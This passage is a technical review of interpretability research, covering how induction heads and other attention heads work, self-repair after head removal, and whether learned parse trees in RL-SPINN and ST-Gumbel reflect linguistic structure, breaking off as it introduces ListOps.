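Researchers can also use attention weights to study each head as one working part of a language model, rather than to score the input words. They try to establish what the head reads, what it writes, and how the model's behaviour changes when they alter the head. A heat map of its attention weights then describes one step of a computation, and it helps to explain a prediction only if experiments support the steps before and after it.

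### What a head reads and what it writes

At position i, a head compares the vector xᵢ with the vector xⱼ at each position it can attend to, and gives each pair a score. Leaving out a scaling constant, the score is

sᵢⱼ = xᵢ · M xⱼ

where M is a matrix of learned numbers. Softmax turns the scores into attention weights, and a second learned matrix, V, transforms each xⱼ before the head averages them. M is the query–key part of the head, which sets where it attends. V is the value–output part, which sets what it moves from there. The weights come out of the first part and go into the second, so a heat map shows neither why the head attended to a word nor what it took from it.

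### How an induction head repeats a pattern

The best-known account of this kind concerns induction heads, which continue a sequence A B … A with B. For example, if a text has mentioned "Aunt Sally" and reaches "Aunt" again, they continue it with "Sally". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how two heads in different layers do this together.

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head at "Sally" attends one position back and adds information about "Aunt" to the vector at "Sally".
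2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second "Aunt" compares that word with what each earlier vector records about the word before it. The vector at "Sally" matches.
3. The induction head therefore attends to "Sally", copies it, and makes "Sally" more likely as the next word.

The induction head's heat map highlights "Sally", but the head attends there because the word before it is "Aunt". According to Olsson and colleagues, the attended word itself has little effect on where the head attends. If the aunt were called Mary, the head would attend to "Mary" for the same reason. A model with one layer can't do this, because the score for "Sally" has to depend on the word before it, and a head in an earlier layer must first copy information about that word to the position of "Sally".

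A different mechanism can produce the same heat map. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence that in GPT-2 the earlier head attends from the second "Aunt" to the first and copies its position. The induction head then attends to the next position. They also found a few heads in their larger models that attend where an induction head would but make the attended word less likely. Someone who saw only the heat maps could not tell these cases apart.

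To identify induction heads, Olsson and colleagues gave models random sequences of tokens and then repeated them. A head counts as an induction head if it attends to the token that followed the current one the first time and raises that token's probability. Because the sequences are random, a head can't pass this test by relying on common word pairs learned in training.

### Testing the account

Olsson and colleagues asked whether induction heads explain in-context learning, which they define as a model predicting later tokens in a text better than earlier ones. They measured how much prediction improved between the 50th and the 500th token. In models with more than one layer, this gain rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. (A gain of 0.4 nats means the probability of the right token is typically about 1.5 times as high.) Induction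 heads appeared in the same period. The timing is suggestive, but another ability that also needs two layers might have developed at the same time.

They therefore changed the architecture so that each position's key, the vector that other positions are matched against, could include part of the previous position's key. This makes induction possible in a single layer. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, which they otherwise barely show, and two-layer models developed it earlier.

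The strongest evidence came from removing heads after training. In small models with only attention layers, nearly all the in-context learning seemed to come from induction heads. Removing most of the other heads increased the measured gain from context, probably because a model that predicts worse in general has more to gain from it. In small models that also had feed-forward networks, Olsson and colleagues considered the result only suggestive. They did not run this test on their full-scale models, which had up to 13 billion parameters.

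In a comment published with the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reported a more direct test of the attention patterns. Jain and Wallace had looked for different weights that left a prediction unchanged. Scherlis and colleagues worked out what the weights should be if the account were right, put those weights into two-layer models, and compared the resulting error with the error after removing the head. For the previous-token head, weights that always pointed to the previous token recovered 99% of the difference. For the induction head, weights that went only to the first token and to exact A B … A matches recovered about 65%. Adding matches on two preceding tokens recovered another 10%, which still left about a quarter of the head's effect unexplained, even in a very small model.

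Later work has extended the removals to larger models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) replaced the outputs of all induction heads with zeros while models predicted artificial token sequences. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to the level of guessing, and one with 3 billion did much worse but still better than guessing. Removing the same number of randomly chosen other heads had little or no effect. This control is important because removing that many heads might have hurt performance regardless of which heads they were.

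It is harder to establish what induction heads do in ordinary text. In their largest model, Olsson and colleagues found one that also attended to the matching word when the same sentence appeared in English, French and German. They studied another on lines such as "April frog: 0", where the label depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. At the colon, about 65% of its attention went to earlier lines of the same kind. Olsson and colleagues picked out these examples, however, and did not remove the heads to test whether the model's performance depended on them.

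In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) developed a theory of how the mechanism arises in a modified two-layer transformer trained on a minimal task. They proved that training stays within 19 dimensions of the space of possible weights, and found that only three of these account for the induction head. The time the head takes to appear grows with the square of the context length.

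### Tracing why a head attends to a word

The account of induction heads came from small models and simple sequences. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) tries to explain individual attention scores in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model. Anthropic's earlier diagrams of the model's computations had taken the attention weights as given. For a prompt like the one about Aunt Sally, such a diagram showed only that the model produced "Sally" because it had attended to "Sally", an explanation Kamath and colleagues call unhelpful.

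Their method uses sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rewrite a model's internal vector as a sum of a few features. Each feature is a direction that a person can often label, such as "first name". If the vector at the attending position contains features uₘ with strengths pₘ, and the vector at the attended position contains features vₙ with strengths rₙ, then the score splits into one term for each pair:

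sᵢⱼ = Σₘ Σₙ pₘ rₙ (uₘ · M vₙ) + remainder

If two features have strengths 2 and 3, and the head's matrix gives the pair a value of 0.5, that pair adds 3 to the attention score. The rest of the score comes from other pairs, from constant terms, and from whatever the features fail to capture. Listing the largest terms shows which features made the head attend where it did. A second calculation shows how much of one feature's influence on another passed through each head, so researchers know which heads to examine.

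In the "Sally" example, the important heads responded to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Kamath and colleagues then reduced the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only where these heads compute their attention scores, so the heads could still have copied "Sally" if they had attended to it. The model stopped repeating the name and predicted other typical names for aunts, which is good evidence that the match on these features mattered.

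Kamath and colleagues also used the method to study how Haiku checks a statement. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the color of a banana is yellow, and "No" when asked whether it is red. One group of heads attended from the color word to "banana" when the two fitted together, and another group did so when they didn't. The two groups wrote different features, which led to the two answers. The researchers found no clear evidence that the model first worked out the banana's color and then compared, as they had expected. When they weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one on the attending side of the heads, attention shifted from the first group to the second and the answer changed to "No". The same heads seemed to help check whether 18 + 5 = 23.

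The attention weights are an essential step here because the answer depends on which heads attend to "banana". But a heat map averaged over all heads might look much the same for both answers, since both groups of heads attend to that word. Reading the answer from the weights requires knowing what each group writes.

The method explains the scores before softmax, but a word's final weight also depends on the scores of the other words. A head may attend to "Sally" partly because something lowered the score of every alternative. The method captures this information, but researchers have to find it by hand. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, Kamath and colleagues changed the answer by moving a "correct answer" feature to another option. They could not fully trace how the model had computed that feature, because the parts the autoencoder had failed to capture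 hid the inputs from other words.

The labels they give heads describe a role on one prompt, and they don't expect a head to do only that job on other prompts. Their edits may also produce unnatural internal vectors, as discussed earlier. The results explain a few predictions well, but it isn't yet known how many others they fit.

### Giving function words more attention

These experiments alter heads with a suspected role, whereas Dangal and Shakya changed all heads at once in the experiment on articles, prepositions and punctuation marks. They suspected that these tokens pass context along a text in short steps. If that is right and the tokens received too little attention, increasing it should help the model use distant context.

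The experiments added 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2 to the words' attention scores. GPT-2 had ten runs of 100 texts, OPT-1.3B had five runs of 50, and the two LLaMA models had two runs each. The result for GPT-2 was null, and its largest improvement at any distance was 0.33 percentage points. OPT gained 2.82 points at a distance of 15 tokens and lost 1.53 at 40, with a net effect near zero. The larger LLaMA's biggest loss was 5.03 points, at a distance of 10. That loss came with the smallest addition, 0.1, which is a reason to suspect chance.

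Adding 2 to a word's score multiplies its attention weight by e², about 7.4, relative to words without the addition. It is a little puzzling, then, that the average weight on the favoured words rose by only 16 to 24%. In a single attention step, that would happen if those words already had about 80% of the attention. Changes in later layers may also have offset part of the increase.

The null results count against the idea that a general shortage of attention to function words limits these models, but they don't show that attention weights have no effect on behaviour. Adding attention to function words may help one head and disrupt another, for example by drawing a previous-token head away from the previous token. The extra weight also has little effect where a head's value–output part moves little information. Two runs of a LLaMA model are too few to rule out a modest effect.

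Dangal and Shakya conclude that function words contribute through what their vectors contain rather than how much attention they receive. To support this, they inserted commas at likely clause boundaries. In GPT-2, at a distance of 80 tokens, the commas still lowered the probability of the target word slightly, by 0.007, compared with 0.029 for random content words. But they inserted the content words at random places, so position may explain part of the difference.

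Their last experiment is weaker than they suggest. They gave each model four facts about people with invented names and tested whether it ranked the right name above the other three. They compared each model's success with how much its average attention fell between distances of 5 and 80 tokens.

| Model | Fall in attention at 80 tokens | Right name ranked first at 80 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 81.7% | 84.0% |
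| LLaMA, 1 billion parameters | 89.7% | 58.5% |
| GPT-2 | 91.8% | 10.0% |

Of the three models, the one whose attention fell least did best, and the one whose attention fell most did worst. This is the order the fall in attention would predict, although Dangal and Shakya write that the difference between OPT and LLaMA goes against it. Three models that differ in size and design can't establish a link between attention and performance, but this comparison isn't evidence against one. Their view has better support from another result: OPT and LLaMA both found the right name more often at longer distances, where they attended less. However, the spacing between the facts also changed with distance, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of distance.

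### When other parts compensate

Removing a head can also have little effect because later layers compensate for the loss. To measure this compensation, researchers compare the head's direct and total effects on the score of the next word. The direct effect is what the head's own output adds to the score. The total effect is how much the score changes when researchers replace that output and let all later layers react. If a head adds 0.5 directly but the score falls by only 0.2 when its output is replaced, later layers have made up the other 0.3.

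*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports that later parts of a language model can compensate when an attention layer is disrupted. The researchers gave a seven-billion-parameter model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport a person plays, and replaced the output of a whole attention layer with its output on other prompts. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the model, where compensation was strongest, later parts restored about 70% of the answer's lost score. Some of this recovery came from another attention layer that contributed more, and the rest came from late feed-forward networks that normally lower the leading answer's score and now lowered it less.

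The training had not included dropout, which switches off random parts of a network so that it learns to cope without them. Dropout therefore can't be the general explanation, and McGrath and colleagues could only guess at the cause.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads instead of layers and used ordinary text from the models' training data. For many heads in later layers, the rest of the model still compensated for the removal on average, and this held across several model families and sizes. The amount of compensation varied widely between tokens, from hardly any to so much that the correct token scored higher without the head than with it.

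Perhaps 30% of the compensation for a removed head came from a step that involves no other head. Before a transformer computes its final scores, it divides the vector by a measure of its length. Suppose the right word has a score of 10, of which a head supplies 0.5. Removing the head leaves 9.5, but if the vector also becomes slightly shorter, dividing by the smaller length may raise every score by 2%. The final score is then 9.69, so the head seems to have contributed 0.31 instead of 0.5.

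A weak effect after removing a head is therefore poor evidence that the head was unimportant in the intact model. Redundancy also complicated erasure tests on older classifiers, but there the repeated evidence in a text may all have counted from the start, whereas a compensating head may contribute only once another is gone. McGrath and colleagues ask whether the original head or its backup is responsible for the output. The original head seems the better explanation of a particular prediction, since it acted at the time. The backup helps explain what the model would do without the original head.

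Experimenters can reduce the problem by holding other parts of the model fixed. To stop Haiku from repeating "Sally", Kamath and colleagues had to alter between 3 and 10% of its heads. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, altering fewer than half as many was enough. They suspect that downstream heads had been compensating by attending to "Sally" when the altered ones no longer did.

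### How far these accounts reach in large models

Researchers have come close to a full account only for very small models. Olsson and colleagues could read the induction mechanism directly from the weights of an attention-only model, but not from models with feed-forward networks. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes one obstacle, using a transformer with a single layer. A model stores many features in vectors of limited size, so its weights can link two features strongly even if they never occur together in real text. A query–key match that looks important in the weights may therefore have no effect on the model's behaviour.

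Anthropic researchers have also built a tool for examining heads in large models, described in *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026). It follows earlier tools that show how a neuron or feature behaves across a large body of text. It should help with heads whose roles are known from only one prompt, though researchers still need an intervention to test a description of a head's behaviour.

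Two leading groups have given up complete explanation as their main goal. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems with more direct practical use. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports a similar change at Anthropic, which now favours work likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but Lindsey also argues that the work is urgent, because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning and investigators need to know what drove particular cases of misbehaviour. A partial account of one decision may be enough to explain such a case, if interventions support it.

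Some researchers are more hopeful about the original goal. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, and that the field misread early evidence as showing that networks were hopelessly tangled. Attention heads pose a further problem that this hypothesis about neurons doesn't cover, because a head's effect depends on both the match between two positions and what the head moves between them.

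## Trees learned while classifying sentence pairs

Unlike attention weights, the tree a network builds records exactly which vectors it merged and in what order. In 2016 and 2017, two groups reported that networks that learned their own trees classified sentences better than networks that used trees from a parser. If so, the learned trees might reveal structure that matters for understanding language and that linguists' trees lack. They would then be worth studying for what they show about language, as well as for how the network reached its predictions.

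### The results in favour of learned trees

*Learning to Compose Words into Sentences with Reinforcement Learning* (Yogatama, Blunsom and colleagues, 2016) compared several orders of merging in otherwise similar networks. The table gives accuracy on SST (single sentences) and SNLI (sentence pairs).

| Order of merging | SST | SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Right to left | 83.9 | 79.1 |
| Left to right | 84.7 | 80.2 |
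| Parser's tree | 85.3 | 78.5 |
| Learned tree | 86.5 | 80.5 |

Learned trees scored highest on both tasks. They also beat the parser's trees at rating how closely two sentences are related and at predicting the words of the next sentence. On SNLI, however, the parser's trees did worse than plain left-to-right merging, and the learned trees beat it by only 0.3 points, or 30 of the 10,000 test pairs.

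Choi, Yoo and Lee (2017), in *Learning to Compose Task-Specific Tree Structures*, reported a larger gain. Their network scored 85.6% on SNLI, compared with 83.2% for SPINN, an earlier network trained to reproduce a parser's trees. On SST it scored 90.7%, compared with 88.0% for a network that used the treebank's trees. They suggested that the best structure may differ from task to task. Given the same sentence, their SNLI network grouped "i love this" first, while their SST network grouped "this very much" first. Both networks split another sentence at the word "which", as a linguist might. These are a few chosen examples, and neither group examined the trees systematically.

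### RL-SPINN: learning to shift and reduce

Later papers call Yogatama and colleagues' network RL-SPINN. It reads a sentence from left to right and keeps a stack of vectors for the words and phrases it has read so far. At each step it takes one of two actions.

- Shift puts the next word on top of the stack.
- Reduce takes the top two vectors off the stack, merges them with a Tree-LSTM, and puts the result back.

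A sentence of N words needs N shifts and N − 1 reduces, and their order determines the tree. For "the film was bad", the sequence shift, shift, reduce, shift, shift, reduce, reduce merges "the" with "film", then "was" with "bad", then the two phrases. Reducing whenever the stack holds two vectors gives a tree that always branches left. Shifting all four words before reducing gives one that always branches right.

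A small network chooses each action from the top two vectors on the stack and the next word. Because the choice has no useful gradient, Yogatama and colleagues trained this part by reinforcement learning:

1. The network draws a sequence of actions at random, according to its current probabilities.
2. It builds the sentence vector along the resulting tree and predicts a label.
3. The reward is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label.
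4. Training makes the actions more likely if the reward was high and less likely if it was low.

Suppose the network usually gives the correct label a probability of 0.5, for a reward of −0.69, and one tree raises the probability to 0.6, for a reward of −0.51. The usual version of the method compares each reward with a running average. Since this reward is above the average, every action that built the tree becomes a little more likely. That includes any bad merges that the good ones outweighed, because the whole sequence gets only one reward.

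### ST-Gumbel: merging the best-scoring neighbours

Choi and colleagues' network, usually called ST-Gumbel, starts with a row of word vectors and uses no stack. It repeats three steps until one vector is left.

1. It merges every pair of neighbours with a Tree-LSTM, which gives a candidate vector h for each pair.
2. It scores each candidate as q·h, where q is a learned vector that is the same for every sentence.
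3. It keeps one candidate, which replaces its two parts in the row, and discards the others.

For "the film was bad", the network starts with three candidates: "the film", "film was" and "was bad". If their scores are 2, 0 and 1, softmax turns them into probabilities of 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. After training, the network always keeps the best candidate, so it merges "the" with "film". During training, it draws one at random with these probabilities, which lets it try other trees, and it computes gradients with a straight-through estimator.

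These gradients are much less noisy than a single reward for the whole tree. Choi and colleagues report that their network trained on SNLI in under two hours, while RL-SPINN took three to four days.

### Testing both models in the same conditions

Williams, Drozdov and Bowman (2018), in *Do latent tree learning models identify meaningful structure in sentences?*, rebuilt both models in a shared codebase to examine the trees they learned. They trained the models on SNLI and on MultiNLI, which has 433,000 sentence pairs labelled in the same way but with longer sentences from more varied sources. They expected the harder sentences to encourage more consistent trees.

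They trained each model five times, with different random starts and training settings, and tested the best of the five. They also trained networks that used a parser's trees, random trees, or balanced trees that split the sentence as evenly as possible. In most networks, a recurrent layer read the sentence in both directions before any merging began. The table gives accuracy with and without this layer.

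| Source of the trees | MultiNLI, with layer | MultiNLI, without | SNLI, with layer | SNLI, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parser | 68.2 | 67.6 | 81.9 | 81.7 |
| Network trained to imitate the parser | 68.1 | 67.8 | 81.6 | 82.4 |
| Random | 68.0 | 66.2 | 81.6 | 80.4 |
| Balanced | 68.2 | 66.5 | 81.9 | 81.3 |
| ST-Gumbel | 69.5 | 67.5 | 83.3 | 83.7 |
| RL-SPINN | 67.3 | 67.4 | 81.7 | 82.3 |

ST-Gumbel kept its advantage over the network that imitates the parser. With the recurrent layer, it scored 1.4 points higher on MultiNLI and 1.7 points higher on SNLI, and the two networks differ only in how they learned to choose trees. But a plain LSTM, which reads the words in order and builds no tree, scored 69.1% on MultiNLI and 82.6% on SNLI. ST-Gumbel beat the LSTM by 0.4 points on MultiNLI, which is within the sampling error for a test set of about ten thousand pairs. RL-SPINN did no better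 than a matched network trained on the parser's trees, and it did worse than the LSTM.

The LSTM also matched or beat every network that used the parser's trees. Williams and colleagues concluded that correct syntax has little value for this task, at least with this way of merging. This weakens the original argument for learned trees, because beating the parser's trees is not a demanding test on these tasks.

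### What the trees looked like

If ST-Gumbel had discovered a better grammar of English, separately trained copies should have discovered roughly the same one. Williams and colleagues therefore calculated self-F1 between the five copies of each model. They also compared the trees with the Penn Treebank's trees for Wall Street Journal articles and with trivial trees. The table shows averages for the networks with a recurrent layer. Depth is the average number of merges between a word and the top of the tree. All columns except the treebank one are for MultiNLI sentences.

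| Trees | Self-F1 | F1, treebank | F1, left-branching | F1, right-branching | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the parser | 73.2 | 54.3 | 19.2 | 36.2 | 6.1 |
| ST-Gumbel | 49.9 | 19.0 | 32.6 | 37.5 | 4.1 |
| RL-SPINN | 92.7 | 13.2 | 95.0 | 13.5 | 8.6 |
| Random | 32.6 | 21.3 | 27.9 | 28.0 | 4.4 |
| Balanced | 100 | 21.3 | 21.7 | 36.8 | 3.9 |

RL-SPINN's self-F1 of 92.7 is weak evidence of a grammar because its trees are mostly left-branching. Two trees that each share 95% of their phrases with the left-branching tree must share at least 90% with each other. Without the recurrent layer, the agreement with left-branching trees was 99.1, and the few exceptions were nearly all in sentences of fewer than seven words. RL-SPINN had learned to reduce whenever it could. To do this, it needs only one large number in the part that chooses actions and can ignore the words. A network that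 merges this way is roughly an ordinary recurrent network reading from left to right.

Yogatama and colleagues had seen signs of this in their own model. On SNLI, its trees had an F1 of 41.7 against a parser's trees, compared with 41.4 for left-branching trees. Its trees included sensible phrases such as "a boy" and "wearing sunglasses", but also "outside a" and "playing frisbee in". Williams and colleagues could tune RL-SPINN to produce trees like these, but when they tuned it only for accuracy, its trees branched left. In one of their early runs the trees branched right, so the direction seems to depend partly on chance during training.

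ST-Gumbel's trees are more varied, and the trees from different copies of it match each other more than random trees do. Still, about half the phrases in one copy's tree are missing from another's. ST-Gumbel's trees match the treebank slightly less than random trees do. They contain 18.8% of the treebank's noun phrases and 9.9% of its prepositional phrases, compared with 22.3% and 16.0% for random trees. Trees from the network that imitates the parser contain 49.3% and 39.3%, so the test can detect linguistic structure.

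An example from Williams and colleagues shows how different the trees can be. Brackets mark the phrases that ST-Gumbel and the parser built for the same sentence.

- ST-Gumbel: (((He swung) (at the)) ((brute with) (his (sword .))))
- Parser: (He ((swung (at (the brute))) (with (his sword))) .)

The two trees have no phrase in common except the whole sentence. The parser's phrases can stand alone or be replaced by a pronoun. For example, "him" can replace "the brute", and "with his sword" can stand alone as an answer to how he swung. The phrase "brute with" in the learned tree can't stand alone or be replaced by a pronoun.

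### Regularities at the edges and around negation

Some patterns did recur in ST-Gumbel's trees. The model merged the first two words of a sentence in 77.4% of its trees, compared with about 50% for random and balanced trees, and it merged the last two words about as often. Merging the first two words gives a sensible phrase when a sentence starts with "the dog" but not when it starts with "Kings frequently". Merging the last two nearly always joins a word to the final full stop. Williams and colleagues knew of no grammatical reason for either pattern and suspected a bias in the model's design.

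These tendencies also raise self-F1. If every copy merges the words at both ends of a sentence and tends to build shallow trees, the copies' trees will share more phrases than random trees do, even if the copies have learned nothing about grammar. It is unclear how much of the difference between 49.9 and 32.6 is due to this.

The most promising regularity was that ST-Gumbel joined negation words such as "not", "n't" and "no" to the next word about 67% of the time, and did so in every copy. Random trees did this 34% of the time and balanced trees 50%. Without the recurrent layer, some copies did it more than 90% of the time, though others did it less. Negation matters a great deal for deciding whether two sentences contradict each other, so a network might well benefit from handling it early.

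But the rule works only when the negation applies to the next word alone. For "not at all", the network first merged "not" with "at", which has no clear meaning as a phrase. It also treated prepositions, articles and adverbs inconsistently. From a sentence about briefly discussing "the Nazi angle", it built the phrases "we briefly" and "discussed the". Most linguistic theories require every phrase to contribute its own meaning to the sentence, and under that requirement "briefly" would describe "we" instead of the discussion.

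### Why shallow trees might help

ST-Gumbel's trees have an average depth of 4.1, close to that of balanced trees (3.9) and well below that of the parser's trees (5.7). Williams and colleagues suggest this shallowness as a possible reason for the model's accuracy. In a balanced tree over eight words, information about each word passes through three merges before reaching the sentence vector, whereas in a left-branching tree, information about the first word passes through seven. Each merge can lose some of that information, so a shallow tree may be easier to learn from even if its phrases make no sense.

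The probabilities that ST-Gumbel assigned to possible merges fit this account. Many merges that would have made the tree unnecessarily deep had a probability below one in ten billion, while each of the other merges usually had a probability above one in a hundred. Training had strongly biased the network toward shallow trees, but only weakly toward particular shallow trees.

Depth can't be the whole explanation, because balanced trees are slightly shallower and scored 1.3 points lower on MultiNLI. Williams and colleagues say they have no fully satisfying explanation for ST-Gumbel's success. *On Tree-Based Neural Sentence Modeling* (2018) found that trivial trees did better than both learned and parsed trees on other tasks too.

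### When the two halves of the network learn at different speeds

RL-SPINN's trees may be poor because of how it was trained, rather than because better trees would be useless. *Cooperative Learning of Disjoint Syntax and Semantics* (Havrylov, Kruszewski and Joulin, 2019) describes a problem called coadaptation. The merging function learns quickly from precise gradients, while the part that chooses the tree learns slowly from noisy rewards. Early in training, the merging function adapts to whatever trees it receives. Other trees then give worse predictions because the merging function has been trained less on them, so the network keeps using the trees it started with.

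To prevent this, Havrylov and colleagues gave the two parts separate parameters, whereas in ST-Gumbel the same Tree-LSTM builds the candidates and supplies the vectors for scoring them. They also compared each tree's reward with the reward for the network's current best guess for the same sentence, so that a hard sentence wouldn't count against every tree, and they limited how far the tree probabilities could move in one update. These changes worked very well on an artificial arithmetic task for which the correct tree is known.

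On ordinary language, the better training improved accuracy but not the trees. The new model scored 70.7% on MultiNLI, 1.2 points above ST-Gumbel in Williams and colleagues' tests. Havrylov and colleagues describe the trees across the language tasks as very similar to balanced ones, with no strong preference for any particular grammar. Two of their four MultiNLI models always branched left. The reported variation in accuracy was only 0.3 points, so these two probably predicted about as well as the others. Poor training therefore doesn't fully explain the strange trees, and better trees seem unlikely to improve accuracy much on this task.

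### Three questions about a learned tree

It helps to ask separately whether the network computed along the tree, whether the tree matches linguistics, and whether the tree explains the prediction.

ST-Gumbel is designed to compute along its tree. If the tree contains "brute with", the network merged the vectors for those two words and passed on the result. The tree therefore accurately records the order of merging. Methods that explain a network from the outside, such as LIME, have no close equivalent to this record.

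The trees do not match linguistics, as the treebank scores show, but this has no bearing on whether the network used them.

Whether the tree explains the prediction depends on whether a different tree would have changed it. The most direct test would adapt Jain and Wallace's experiment to trees by keeping the trained network and the sentence, imposing a different tree, and measuring how much the output probabilities change. Neither Williams and colleagues nor the two models' designers report such a test. It would have a familiar weakness, since the merging function might never have been trained on phrases like those in the new tree. This problem should be milder for ST-Gumbel, which drew its trees at random throughout training.

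The existing evidence is indirect. Five copies of ST-Gumbel built rather different trees, but their accuracy on the MultiNLI development set varied by only about 0.7 points, so the task doesn't require one particular set of trees. Wiegreffe and Pinter similarly found that networks can attend to different words and classify equally well, and the ST-Gumbel result has the same limitation as theirs. Each copy learned its own merging function along with its trees, so it might still depend heavily on the trees it builds.

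Even a tree that passed the direct test would describe only part of the computation. The network builds one tree and one vector for each sentence in a pair. It then feeds both vectors, their difference and their coordinate-by-coordinate product into a layer that chooses the label. The network compares the sentences after both trees are complete, so neither tree describes the comparison.

### How information can bypass the tree

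A tree is easiest to interpret if the vector for a phrase depends only on the words in that phrase. The recurrent layer underneath prevents this by mixing information from other words into each word's vector, the same problem the attention classifiers had. When the network merges "brute" with "with", the result may represent much more than those two words. In the extreme case, the recurrent layer would already have summarized the sentence, and the tree would only have to pass that summary up to its root.

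Choi and colleagues added a recurrent layer because a network without one can base its merges only on local information. The layer raised their network's accuracy on SNLI from 84.4% to 85.6%.

Williams and colleagues' results suggest that the choice of tree matters much more when the tree is the only way for words to interact than when a recurrent layer has already combined them. With the recurrent layer, random trees scored 68.0% on MultiNLI and the parser's trees scored 68.2%. Without it, the gap grew from 0.2 to 1.4 points on MultiNLI and from 0.3 to 1.3 on SNLI.

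ST-Gumbel's advantage on MultiNLI depended on the recurrent layer. Without that layer, the network scored 67.5%, slightly below the 67.6% for the parser's trees and the 67.8% for the network that imitates them. On SNLI, ST-Gumbel still led by 1.3 to 2 points without the layer, so the layer can't explain all of its advantage. The learned trees seem to help there in some way that the recurrent layer doesn't.

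RL-SPINN can also combine information in ways that the tree doesn't specify. Its full version has a second recurrent network that reads the stack and the next word at each step and feeds its output into every merge. The representation of a phrase can therefore depend on words outside that phrase. ST-Gumbel doesn't have this second network.

The tree would also be irrelevant if the merging function behaved much like addition, and a Tree-LSTM can do this. It keeps a memory vector c for each phrase and computes it from the memories of the two parts:

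c = f₁ ⊙ c₁ + f₂ ⊙ c₂ + i ⊙ g

Here ⊙ multiplies vectors coordinate by coordinate, g holds new content, and f₁, f₂ and i are gates with values between 0 and 1. If the network learns to keep f₁ and f₂ near 1 and i near 0, then c is close to c₁ + c₂. The memory for the sentence is then roughly the sum of the memories for its words, whatever the tree. Real networks may depend more on the tree than this, but accuracy alone doesn't show how much.

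### Sentences with the subject and object swapped

Nie, Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Analyzing Compositionality-Sensitivity of NLI Models*, tested whether networks trained on SNLI take account of how words are arranged. They swapped the subject and object in each of 971 sentences, much like turning "the dog chased the man" into "the man chased the dog", and had several networks classify how the new sentence related to the old one. In a sample of 100 pairs, people judged that the new sentence contradicted the old one in 84% of cases and followed from it in 2%. ST-Gumbel classified the new sentence as following from the old one in 97.2% of the 971 pairs.

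ST-Gumbel did no better when an adjective was moved from one noun to another. People usually judged that the second sentence neither followed from the first nor contradicted it, but ST-Gumbel classified it as following in 95.9% of cases. A network that ignores word order did the same for 99.9% of these pairs and 99.7% of the swapped ones, so building a tree made very little difference on these tests. A likely reason is that the difference between ST-Gumbel's two sentence vectors was close to zero.

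Insensitivity to word order differs somewhat from insensitivity to the tree. A network given the parser's correct trees also got 92.1% of the swapped pairs wrong in this way. In SNLI, two sentences with the same words seldom mean different things, so training did little to teach the networks the distinction. Nie and colleagues found that networks using syntactic trees did better than sequential ones on natural examples that a model without word order gets wrong.

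The experiment does show that ST-Gumbel could do well on SNLI without using structure as people do. When Nie and colleagues shuffled the words of every training sentence, two other networks, which build no trees, lost only 1.4 points on SNLI and 2 to 4 points on MultiNLI, so most of the task can be done from the words alone. *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025) reviews further evidence that models trained on such pairs rely heavily on words that the two sentences share. When a task hardly needs structure, the label gives a network little information about which tree to build.

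### Whether a treebank is the right standard

Failing to match a treebank would not matter much if the network had learned a different structure that suited its task better. Yogatama and colleagues said from the start that their network might learn something other than conventional English syntax, since they were training it for accuracy. Wu concludes from the later literature that a network doesn't need trees like a linguist's to perform well. Wu also mentions that one common annotation scheme makes the first noun the head of a phrase such as "cats and dogs", but treating the two nouns alike may be a better way to combine their meanings.

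The reference trees are also partly arbitrary. Williams and colleagues converted the treebank's flatter phrases into pairs. This lets a network reach an F1 of 100 in principle, but some of the phrases it would have to match come from the conversion program rather than a linguist.

However, many of the treebank's phrases can be justified without relying on one theory. "I saw the man with the telescope" has two meanings, depending on whether "with the telescope" belongs with "the man" or with "saw the man". A system that understands the sentence has to represent this difference somehow. Williams and colleagues accept that the treebank's grammar is unlikely to be the best one for any task, but they still expect the best one to include noun phrases and prepositional phrases.

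Their stronger argument doesn't need a treebank. If a model had learned a grammar unknown to linguists, copies of it should still agree in ways that a trivial rule can't explain, and an observer should be able to describe patterns in their trees. RL-SPINN's copies agreed because of a trivial rule. ST-Gumbel's agreed only moderately, and the patterns that Williams and colleagues could describe were mostly about position and depth, apart from the rough rule for negation. The argument isn't conclusive, because several different groupings might serve the task equally well, and each copy could have learned one of them thoroughly. But in that case the trees would not reveal a single structure behind the network's success, which was the original hope.

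Classifying sentence pairs may also be a poor way to learn grammar. According to Wu, networks trained to predict or reconstruct text produce trees that match linguists' trees considerably better. Tests on ordinary sentences can't show whether RL-SPINN and ST-Gumbel failed to find a useful structure or didn't need one, so *ListOps* (2018) tested them on artificial sequences that are very hard to solve without the correct tree.

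## Trees tested on data with a known correct structure

Nikita Nangia and Samuel Bowman built *ListOps* from nested lists of operations on single digits. The network has to give each list's result, which is also a single digit. [MAX 2 [MIN 4 7] 0] means the largest of 2, the smaller of 4 and 7, and 0, so the answer is 4. The other two operations are the median and the last digit of the sum. The network has to learn what the symbols mean from 90,000 examples with answers.

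### Why the grouping matters

The correct tree builds each list from left to right, and completes an inner list before adding its result to the outer one.

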